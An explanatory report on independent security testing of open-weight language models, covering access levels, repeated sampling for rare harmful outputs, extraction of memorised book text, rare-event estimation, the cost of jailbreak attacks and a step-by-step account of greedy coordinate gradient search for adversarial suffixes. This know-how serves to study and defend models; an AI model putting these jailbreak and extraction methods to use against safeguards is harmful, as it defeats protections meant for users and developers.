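# Independent security research on open-weight AI models: testing, manipulation and repair

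## What researchers can do with a model on their own machines

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and run the model. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, stay on their developers' servers, and outsiders can reach them only through a website or a programming interface (API). Independent security researchers look for ways to make open-weight models produce outputs or decisions that their developers did not intend, and for ways to prevent this. University groups, companies and individuals can all do this work without the developer's cooperation.

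The models researchers can study this way are only about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). They have also grown very large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a release note from the makers of vLLM, a program for running language models. Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral put the model's weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in October.

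An "open-weight" release includes less than an "open-source" one. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Researchers get the finished network and often have to guess how it was made.

### From text to a probability for every next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The developer fixes the list of possible tokens before training; the list for Kimi K3 has about 160,000 entries, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* model card. Software splits the input text into tokens and replaces each one with a row of numbers, which is 7,168 numbers long in Kimi K3. The rows pass through a stack of layers, 93 in Kimi K3. Each layer multiplies the rows by some of the weights, mixes in information from earlier tokens and outputs new rows. The values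 computed along the way are called activations. They exist only during a run and differ with every input, while the weights stay the same.

After the last layer the model computes a score *z* for each token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the "temperature", a setting that the operator chooses. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the software picks the most likely token more often. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next. Refusals are generated in the same way as any other text, so a model can refuse a request on one run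 and answer it on another.

During training, the developer's software takes the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token at each position in the text, and computes a loss, −log p. In the toy case, if the second token was the right one, the loss is about 1.41. A gradient measures how fast, and in which direction, the loss changes when another quantity changes slightly. The gradients for the three scores are 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09, so raising the second score lowers the loss and raising either of the others increases it. The software carries this calculation backwards through the layers to get a gradient for every weight, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

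A security researcher can run the same calculation while keeping the weights fixed and varying the input. The gradient then indicates which changes to the input would make a chosen output more likely. The backward pass needs the weights and activations, so nobody can carry it out exactly from the model's text output alone.

### Three levels of access

A researcher's kind of access determines how much of this machinery they can reach. The usual terms for the levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what each level allows.

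| Access | What the researcher has | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the researcher's choice | Standard test sets, hand-written attacks, automated search without gradients, attacks carried over from another model |
| Grey-box | Also some internal results, such as the probabilities of tokens | All of the above, plus searches that the probabilities guide |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | All of the above, plus gradient-based attacks, study and alteration of activations, and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) |

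Each level of access includes the one before it. Someone with the weights can compute the probabilities, and someone with the probabilities can draw outputs, but neither step works in reverse. Even the small step from black-box to grey-box access helps a good deal. If a change to the input lowers the probability of a refusal from 99% to 90%, a tester who sees only text will probably get another refusal and learn nothing, while a tester who sees the probabilities knows that the change helped.

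Casper and colleagues add a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including training data, code, documentation and internal test results. Downloading an open-weight model gives full white-box access but often very little outside-the-box access. Access also depends on how a person uses a model, as well as on what its developer has published. Someone who types questions into a company's chat page has black-box access, even if anyone could download the model behind the page.

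### What a local copy adds before anyone looks inside

Downloading a model has advantages even for researchers who never examine its weights or gradients. Hosted services usually charge by the token. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers using their own or rented machines can generate as many tokens as the hardware allows. They pay for the machine instead, by the hour or outright. No vendor caps their queries or suspends their account because the queries look hostile, as queries in a security test generally do.

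A local copy also comes without the vendor's filters. Solaiman and colleagues warn that content filters hidden behind an interface can give a misleading impression of how a model performs. Moonshot AI ran into a similar problem when it compared Kimi K3 with closed rivals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks in one long coding benchmark, which may have lowered its score, according to Kimi K3's model card on Hugging Face. The ambiguity is worse in security work, where a tester often cannot tell whether a hosted service's refusal came from the model or from a filter around it.

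Researchers who run a model on their own machines can also control its version and settings. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) describes a group that tested ChatGPT's mathematical abilities through its website. The group had no official information about which version was answering, could not set the temperature and did not know the default. When a developer retires a hosted model, nobody can repeat the experiments that others ran on it. A downloaded model file does not change, so its user can record the version, temperature, standing instructions and random seed, and another laboratory can start from the same point. Exact repetition still takes some care, because different chips and programs round numbers differently and a tiny difference can change which token the model chooses, but researchers can at least look for the cause of a discrepancy.

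### What published research does with weights

In a study published in October 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Miller and colleagues tried to establish what researchers do with open models that they could not do with closed ones. They chose eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3, and searched for papers that named one of them in the title or abstract. They read up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family, about 550 in all, and found 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. They also read about 200 papers on closed models for comparison.

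They identified eight uses of a model from this reading. Five require the weights, two mostly require them, and one does not. The shares below are percentages of the 258 papers and add up to more than 100% because many papers involved more than one use.

| Use | What it involves | Are weights necessary? | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapting the model to a task or domain | Mostly | 67% |
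| Examination | Analysing weights, activations or architecture | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Shrinking the model to save memory and computation | Yes | 27% |
| Modification | Other changes, for instance to efficiency or behaviour | Yes | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Extending general knowledge with large amounts of text | Yes | 8% |
| Combination | Merging models or joining text and image models | Yes | 8% |
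| Hardware benchmarking | Measuring how models run on particular chips | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting | Giving inputs and studying outputs | No | Not counted |

The two "mostly" entries reflect the limited services that some closed developers sell. As of June 2025, OpenAI let customers fine-tune eight models on up to 512 megabytes of data, using one of three training methods and a few adjustable settings. Customers could follow a few summary measures of the training but could not see what had changed inside the model. OpenAI had halved the data limit from one gigabyte during the CSET study, and Miller and colleagues cite this as an example of what it means to build a research programme on someone else's interface.

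Security work appears under several of these headings, including two projects that would not have been possible through a chat window. One group in the sample used a model's internals to craft images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time. Another group, in Singapore, identified layers that mattered for safety in Llama-2 and Mistral models and edited them to make the models more resistant to attack.

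The sample has limits, most of which are listed in the paper. Searching by model name misses papers that use a model without naming it in the title or abstract. Citation counts are an imperfect measure of importance, American models are over-represented, and no model family in the sample dates from after April 2024. Selecting models by popularity and benchmark scores also left out models such as OLMo, whose developers publish the training data. The figure of 258 out of 550 is therefore not an estimate of the share of AI research that needs weights. The study also has a gap that matters for security, because it excluded papers that only prompted an open model, on the grounds that closed models can be prompted too. It therefore doesn't show how many researchers test local copies through inputs and outputs alone to get unlimited queries and a fixed version.

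### Whether outputs alone are enough

Much of this testing consists of prompting, so it is reasonable to ask what access to the weights adds to a safety assessment. Casper and colleagues asked this about audits, which are structured evaluations of a system against set criteria. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models could do little more than send queries.

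They argue against relying on queries, first because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and guessing is a poor way to find failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as backdoors (behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present). Auditors with only query access also cannot test the model separately from its filters. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault. When a query exposes a failure, auditors learn little about how to repair it beyond training on the failed examples, which may not fix the cause.

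With white-box access, researchers can use gradients to guide their search for failures. Casper and colleagues observe that many black-box attacks rely indirectly on white-box methods. Researchers either build the attack on an open model and try it on a closed one, hoping that it will transfer, or use many queries to estimate a gradient that they could have computed exactly from the weights.

Activations, the numbers a model computes internally, can provide a kind of evidence that outputs cannot. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. The auditor can query the model and look for pandering in the conversations, but finding none in a sample proves little. If the auditor also has the activations, they can train simple classifiers to tell from them whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If every classifier fails, the model probably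 lacks the information it would need to pander. This is stronger evidence but not proof, because the information may be present in a form the classifiers cannot read.

The paper concedes that some black-box attacks are competitive, particularly against language models, and that attacks people write by hand are among the most effective. It responds that the methods find different things. Black-box searches often produce readable sentences, while gradient searches produce strings that look like nonsense and that a human tester would be unlikely to think of. This supports using both, but it does not show that white-box methods will always find more.

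In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors need at least black-box access to the trained model. The same training data or code can lead to many different models, so only the finished model provides firm evidence of how the system behaves. Querying it also exposes no trade secrets. The same test works on models with different designs and does not need rewriting when the developer changes a model's internals. Auditors can repeat tests easily, try situations that have not yet arisen, and examine the whole system as users encounter it.

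Cen and Alur go too far when they describe the results of such audits as guaranteed to be faithful to behaviour in practice. That is true only for the inputs the auditor tried, on the version running that day. But they do not claim that queries always suffice, and where queries leave a gap, they suggest adding token probabilities or evidence from related open models.

An open-weight model has no single deployed system. A bank may run the model behind strict filters while a hobbyist runs the same weights with none. Testing the bank's chatbot shows what its customers will encounter, but little about how the hobbyist's copy behaves. Researchers can instead test the weights alone to see what every user starts from, though they will miss any protection the bank has added. Both results are useful if the researchers make clear which of the two they tested.

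### Hardware and compressed copies

White-box access to an open-weight model is free in principle, but the machines needed to run it cost money. Most of the models in the CSET study have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so they can run on one graphics processing unit (GPU) or a small cluster. A weight stored in 16 bits takes two bytes, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 gigabytes for its weights and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes roughly a fifth more memory than its weights. Developers still release models in this range, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and which Hugging Face's *muse glimmer* (2026) describes as designed for local use.

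The largest models need much more hardware. According to vLLM, Kimi K3 barely fits on a machine with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs and needs at least sixteen of the slightly older B200s. A one-trillion-parameter predecessor needs eight H200 GPUs even with 4-bit weights, according to the hardware guide in vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*. Meta built its large Muse Spark Open to run on Macs, but it needs a Mac with a terabyte of memory (Bell, 2026, *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs*).

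These figures are for running a model, and several white-box techniques need more memory. According to Solaiman and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, takes 810 gigabytes to load at 16 bits and 3.25 terabytes to fine-tune in full. Fine-tuning takes more because gradients and other running values have to be kept in memory alongside the weights. Methods that adjust only a small part of the model need less memory, with some loss of performance.

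Researchers who cannot buy such machines can rent them. In July 2026, the cloud company Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 rented H100s, an older type of GPU, at $64 an hour, so a hundred hours of testing would cost $6,400. A funded laboratory could afford that, but it is far more than most students could pay. Some research centres offer shared machines. The Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer has a user guide, *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, to running a very large open model on a single node of its cluster. Researchers who load the weights themselves keep their white-box access on both rented and shared machines.

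The other way to work with limited hardware is to shrink the model. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, so a 70-billion-parameter model that needed 140 gigabytes needs only 35 at 4 bits. Pruning removes some weights, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. All three produce a model that differs from the original. Miller and colleagues cite tests of extreme compression on Llama-3 models that found significant losses in performance. Those tests measured general ability, and a model could keep its scores while its refusals became less reliable, or the reverse. Kimi K3 is a partial exception because Moonshot AI trained it in its later stages to work with 4-bit weights and released it in that form, so the 4-bit version is the original. With most other models, a researcher who finds a weakness in a compressed copy has to repeat at least the decisive tests on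 the full weights before attributing the weakness to the developer's released model.

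## Brute-force testing: finding rare failures by volume

The simplest thing to do with a local copy of a model is to run it over and over and count the failures. Suppose a prompt produces a certain bad output with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that one run avoids the output is 1 − p, so the chance that n runs all avoid it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the output at least once is therefore

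1 − (1 − p)^n

If the probability of a failure is one in a million, a million runs give only a 63% chance of seeing it. The number of runs needed for a 95% chance is n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p), where p is the probability of failure on each run. Here that is about 3 million. After n runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A hundred clean runs therefore can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%, which would mean nearly 30,000 failures a day on a service that answers the prompt a million times a day.

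Testing a model once on each request can miss many harmful responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which tested five open-weight models trained to refuse harmful requests. They gave each model 313 harmful requests, worded plainly and without any attack. They first took one response to each request, with the software always choosing the most likely token. Then they drew 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1, about 3.1 million per model, and had another model judge which were harmful.

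| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one run | Requests with at least one harmful response, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Mistakes by the judge can inflate these counts. By the formula above, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests as failures even for a perfect model. But the same judge flagged at least one response for only 17.9% of requests with Olmo-3-7B, so its false alarm rate is probably lower than one in 10,000, and most of the Llama and Qwen failures are probably real.

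The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so a tester can't use the average failure rate across prompts as p. If every prompt in a test set fails 1% of the time, 100 tries at each will produce at least one failure on about 63% of them. If one prompt in a hundred always fails and the others never do, the average is the same, but 100 tries will produce failures on only 1% of the prompts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for this variation by fitting a curve to the spread of success rates. From 100 samples, they predicted the success rate of attacks at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method.

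### Reading a probability instead of sampling for it

With a local copy, a researcher can often skip the sampling. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. Suppose a tester is worried about a particular five-token output. After the prompt, its first token has a probability of 0.01, and each of the next four has a probability of 0.1. The output as a whole has a probability of

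0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or one in a million. To get these numbers, the tester gives the model the prompt followed by the five tokens, and the model computes the probabilities at every position in a single pass. By sampling, it would take 3 million runs to be fairly sure of seeing the output once, and around 100 million to estimate its probability to within about 10%.

In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) checked this shortcut on 250 passages from the training data of the open model Pythia 6.9B. They calculated how likely the model was to reproduce the end of each passage when given the beginning, then generated 1,000 samples for each passage. The calculated probabilities matched the observed frequencies. They also show how a single deterministic run can mislead. One model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing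 a certain 50-token text, so a user would need about six tries on average. When the software always chose the most likely token, the model never produced the text, because the correct token ranked second at one position.

The shortcut gives the probability of only one exact string. There are countless ways to word the same harmful answer, and the probability of the behaviour is the sum over all of them, so the figure for one wording is only a lower bound and may be far too low. The probability also depends on the sampling settings. If the software considers only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, any output that needs the 41st has a probability of zero.

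A tester also cannot try every input. A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3's, has 128,000^10, or about 10^51, possible ten-token inputs. A machine that tested a billion of them every second would need more than 10^24 times the age of the universe to finish. Researchers can test exhaustively only when they limit the test to a much smaller set of possibilities.

### What researchers can sweep completely

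A model's vocabulary is small enough to test in full. Developers often build the token list from one collection of text and train the model on another, so some tokens rarely appear in training. The model learns little about these under-trained tokens, and putting one in the input can produce garbled or invented output. The best-known example, SolidGoldMagikarp, inspired the title of Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), which screened the vocabularies of more than twenty open-weight models.

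Land and Bartolo first looked in each model's weights for tokens that were barely trained. In many models, the input rows for unused tokens shrink towards zero during training or stay at a low starting value, so an unusually small row suggests such a token. For models that use the same rows for input and output, they measured how closely each row resembled those of tokens known to be unused. They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

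In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which has 128,256 tokens, Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 of 2,540 candidates as under-trained. In Gemma 2B, a small Google model, they confirmed 3,161 of 5,117. In GPT-NeoX 20B, they confirmed only 10 of 993, probably because its developers had built the token list from the same text they used for training. To see what the 2% cut-off missed, they also ran the prompting test on all 49,575 eligible tokens of the open model OLMo and found 191 under-trained tokens. The top 2% contained 175 of these, so looking at the weights first found 92% of the under-trained tokens with a fiftieth of the prompting.

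Under-trained tokens can break programs that rely on a model's output, and attackers may be able to use them to weaken its safeguards. Developers who have the list can use software to strip these tokens from inputs. Land and Bartolo also found configuration errors, including one in how Gemma's software handled the tokens for HTML tags, and the Gemma team released a fix after they reported it. However, the sweep covers only single tokens, not combinations such as the roughly 16 billion possible pairs in Llama 3.

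Researchers can also keep the prompts fixed and vary the sampling settings. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds, which produced 70,080 responses. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts. Between seeds, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label at temperature 0, where the output should hardly vary, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0 to rounding differences on the hardware and inconsistency in the judge.

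Many of these changes are weak evidence of danger, because a switch from refusal to partial compliance counts as much as a switch to full compliance. Llama 3.1 8B, the model Larsen examined most closely, was by far the least consistent on requests for copyrighted text. The share of prompts with a changed label also depended on the judge, and for that model it was 32% under one judge and 27% under another. A single response from the same model agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% at temperature 1. A grid of this size is good at finding prompts on which a model responds inconsistently, but not at finding rare failures, because twenty responses without a failure, even if fully independent, rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

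The most thorough sweeps check a known text for memorisation, which is a model's ability to reproduce passages from its training data word for word. This is a security problem when the data includes personal information. Hayes and colleagues point out that an attacker seeking a phone number or card number can often verify it elsewhere, so one success among many tries may be enough. Books are convenient test cases because researchers already have the full text for comparison.

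Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection that several developers had used for training. They took a window of 100 tokens at the start of a book, used the first 50 as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*.

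They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%. This is a strict threshold for 50 tokens in a row, because the model has to give each token a probability of about 87% on average. Sampling would have been impractical at this scale. A tester needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a passage right at the threshold, or 81 million samples to test every window in *The Great Gatsby*. Even with one pass per window, the whole project took 394 days of GPU time.

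Most models had memorised little of most books. But passages that Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 1% chance of generating covered 91% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 25% for the older Llama 1 65B and 0.4% for Pythia 12B. An average would not have shown this, because only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages met the threshold for the same model. Cooper and colleagues then generated nearly the whole Harry Potter book from its first few words, using a deterministic search for the most probable text and inserting the chapter headings where the model would have stopped. The result scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

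They also tested the method for false alarms, using books the models could not have seen. In a novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training, no continuation outside the copyright notice had a probability above 10^-15, far below the threshold of 10^-3. False alarms are therefore unlikely, but the method can miss memorised text, because a sweep can cover every page of a book while testing only one way of prompting for it. With 50-token prompts, it found about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B, and with 800-token prompts it found nearly 80%.

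### Estimating failures too rare to sample

For most failures, researchers have neither a short list of inputs nor a known text to look for. They can still try to estimate how common a failure is without waiting for it to happen. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods against known probabilities. They used three tiny models with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. A "failure" meant that the model's top choice was a particular token. They ran each model on 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion, to find the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs.

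One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a skewed source that produces the failure more often, then corrects for the skew. Say a failure happens once in a million ordinary inputs, and the skewed source makes the inputs that cause it 10,000 times more common. About 1% of runs then fail, or 655 out of 65,536. Each counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure, which brings the estimate back to one in a million. Wu and Hilton used gradients to choose which tokens to make more likely in the skewed source.

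Their other approach records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, splits each set into two parts and recombines parts from different runs, which turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It can estimate how often the model fails without finding a single failing input, but it works well only if the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling gave better estimates, and both approaches beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a use for the second approach, because some failures may be practically impossible to find by search. In an extreme case, nobody can find an input that makes a cryptographic scrambling function give a chosen output, but it's easy to calculate how often a random input would.

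These results held up only in part. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's raw estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them, which nobody could do for a real failure of unknown probability. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested the methods on the same three models without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no failing input and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest events.

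Parulekar and Liu propose a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If an activation has a 10% chance of passing each of nine successive thresholds on the way to a failure, the failure has a one-in-a-billion chance, but each step is common enough to measure easily. Their estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low. For someone checking for a catastrophic failure, a method that tends to overestimate the probability may be safer. All of this work concerns single tokens in models with at most four layers, while Kimi K3 has 93.

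Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full responses from much larger models. They made a temporarily altered copy of each model that gave harmful answers more often, sampled from it, and corrected for the change by weighting each response by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. The method requires access to the model's weights, both to alter the copy and to calculate the correction. There is also no check on its lowest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion, because 10,000 ordinary samples would almost certainly contain no harmful answers at that rate.

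These probabilities also depend heavily on wording. When another model paraphrased each request 25 times, without attempting an attack, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it went from about one in 7 million to one in 700. An accurate estimate for one phrasing may therefore be a poor guide to how often the model answers harmfully when thousands of users ask the same thing in their own words.

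Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), working mainly at Anthropic, tried to forecast this wider risk in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured the probability of a bad output for each query in a small test set, then predicted the highest probability in a much larger set. To do this, they converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the top scores often rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended it to the size of the larger set.

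When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, some as small as 100 queries, the average error was about a factor of 50. A simpler statistical model had an average error of about a factor of 250, and it underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

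Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, with the limits described above. In a smaller test that sampled real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any query would succeed more than half the time. A larger concern is that the forecasts assume future queries will resemble the test set. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adjust their queries to the model, and the paraphrasing results suggest that even small adjustments matter. The forecasts are therefore more useful for estimating how often ordinary use will go wrong than for predicting what a determined attacker can achieve.

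An attacker who searches for failures will find them faster than the forecasts imply, but a search alone doesn't show how often they would occur in normal use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026) describes an attempt to do both. Its method found inputs that caused severe resource consumption in ten open-weight and two frontier models, and estimated how likely such behaviour was under a specified distribution of prompts.

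### Counting what an attack costs

When an attack is deliberate, the effort it requires matters as much as its success rate. If one model fails on the first try and another on the tenth, a test that allows ten tries records a 100% failure rate for both. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that testers should measure the computation an attacker needs, much as cryptographers rate a cipher by the work needed to break it.

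They measure computation by counting arithmetic operations. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, and computing gradients adds about twice that. They tested ten models on 200 harmful requests, allowing each attack up to ten queries per request. The attack that used the least computation fitted the request into ready-made templates, and the one that used the most searched with gradients for text that would make the model comply. The table shows the share of requests on which each attack succeeded within ten queries, and the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, needed to reach a 50% success rate.

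| Model | Templates: success | Templates: cost to reach 50% | Gradient search: success | Gradient search: cost to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 22.8 | 73% | 399.7 |
| Tulu3 8B, trained on example answers | 50% | 52.4 | 31% | Not reached |
| Tulu3 8B, after preference training | 67% | 40.9 | 52% | 521.2 |
| Tulu3 8B, final version | 90% | 25.7 | 54% | 503.6 |
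| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 21.2 | 36% | Not reached |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 83% | 24.5 | 67% | 189.0 |

Against the larger Qwen2.5 model, templates reached the halfway mark at about one-eighteenth of the cost of gradient search. Reporting only the gradient results would make that model look much harder to attack than it is. The Tulu3 rows show that later training can undo earlier protection, since templates succeeded far more often against the final version than against the first, and at half the cost. Extra safety training made template attacks on Qwen3-4B-SafeRL slightly more expensive but left the model more vulnerable to gradient search.

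Operation counts have their own problems. Gradient search used 20 times more operations against the larger Qwen2.5 model than against the smaller one, but the larger model has about 15 times as many weights, so most of the increase comes from the extra computation needed to run it. The count also leaves out the hours people spent devising the templates. And the attacks were not designed around any particular model's defences, so a skilled attacker might get better results with fewer operations.

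Cisco's tests of open-weight models take the more common approach of reporting success rates for prompts. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) ran automated attacks on eight models. Attacks spread over several turns succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time, two to ten times as often as attacks in a single message. They found Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 more vulnerable to long conversations, while Google's Gemma 3 had more balanced results across the two kinds of attack.

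Chang and colleagues conclude that open models cannot keep up their safeguards over long exchanges. That may be right, but a longer conversation also gives the attacker more chances. If a single message works 10% of the time, at least one of ten independent tries will work 65% of the time, even if the model is no weaker at the end than at the beginning. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to compare long conversations with repeated single messages, using the same total number of messages. Other researchers can run this comparison because the weights of all eight models are public. The paper also recommends "professional AI security solutions", and Cisco, which sells security products, has a commercial interest in alarming results.

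## Using gradients to find inputs that change the output

Random testing spends most of its runs on inputs that make no difference. A researcher with the weights can instead calculate which changes to an input would move the output most. A very small model shows how. Suppose a lender describes each applicant with three numbers. The model multiplies them by the weights 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, adds the results and subtracts 0.3, and the lender approves anyone who scores above zero. An applicant with the numbers 1, 2 and 1 scores

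0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.3 = −0.2

and gets a rejection. In a linear model like this one, the gradient of the score with respect to the inputs is just the list of weights. Raising the first and third inputs raises the score, and so does lowering the second. Moving each input by 0.15 in the helpful direction gives 1.15, 1.85 and 1.15, which adds 0.15 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.24. The new score is 0.04, an approval.

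The effect grows with the number of inputs. If a model has 100,000 inputs, such as the pixel values of an image, and its weights are all 0.5 in size, moving every input by 0.00001 in the right direction changes the score by 0.5. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about 0.0016, roughly 300 times less. A change too faint to see can therefore alter what an image classifier outputs, even though random noise of the same strength almost never does. In a neural network, the gradient also changes as the inputs change, so the researcher takes a small step, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

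### Why text is harder

A researcher can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot change a token slightly, because tokens are discrete. Someone with a local copy of the model can instead make small changes to the rows of numbers that represent the tokens inside it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, call such attacks relatively trivial to construct. But the altered rows usually match no real tokens, so nobody could type the result into a chat window.

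The gradient is also less reliable for text. It gives the slope of the loss at the current input, and replacing a token is a jump to somewhere else. Suppose each token's row has only two numbers, the current token's row is (1, 0), and the gradient of the loss is (0.5, −2). To estimate the effect of a replacement, the researcher multiplies each number in the gradient by the change in the matching number of the row, and adds the results:

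| Replacement | Its row | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Token A | (0, 1) | 0.5 × (−1) + (−2) × 1 = −2.5 |
| Token B | (2, 0.5) | 0.5 × 1 + (−2) × 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Token C | (1, −1) | 0.5 × 0 + (−2) × (−1) = +2 |

Token A looks best, but the slope may change between the current token and A, so B could have the lower loss. The estimates are good enough to discard C, but the researcher has to run the model on both A and B to choose between them.

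### Greedy coordinate gradient search

Zou and colleagues built their method, greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), on this combination of rough estimates and exact tests. Imagine a language model that reads an application and answers in one word, and a researcher who wants to know whether added text can make it answer "approve". If "approve" has a probability of 0.001, the loss is −log(0.001), or about 6.9. For a target of several tokens, the losses add up. The researcher puts 20 filler tokens after the application and then repeats four steps:

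1. Run the model forwards and backwards once to estimate the effect of every possible replacement at each of the 20 positions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, this gives 640,000 estimates.
2. Keep the 256 most promising tokens at each position, a shortlist of 5,120 swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these at random and run the model on each to get its exact loss.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest loss and start again from the new text.

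Over 500 rounds, this takes 256,000 exact tests, while testing every swap in every round would take 320 million. If the search raises the probability of "approve" to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. The method is called "greedy" because it always takes the best swap available, even when a worse one might lead to a better result later.

An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked almost the same way, but it chose one position in advance and tested replacements only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tests per round and used each to try to make a model output exact strings. With the open model Vicuna 7B, GCG succeeded on 88% of strings and AutoPrompt on 25%. With Llama 2 7B, the rates were 57% and 3%, so a tester who had only AutoPrompt would have concluded that Llama 2 was nearly immune.

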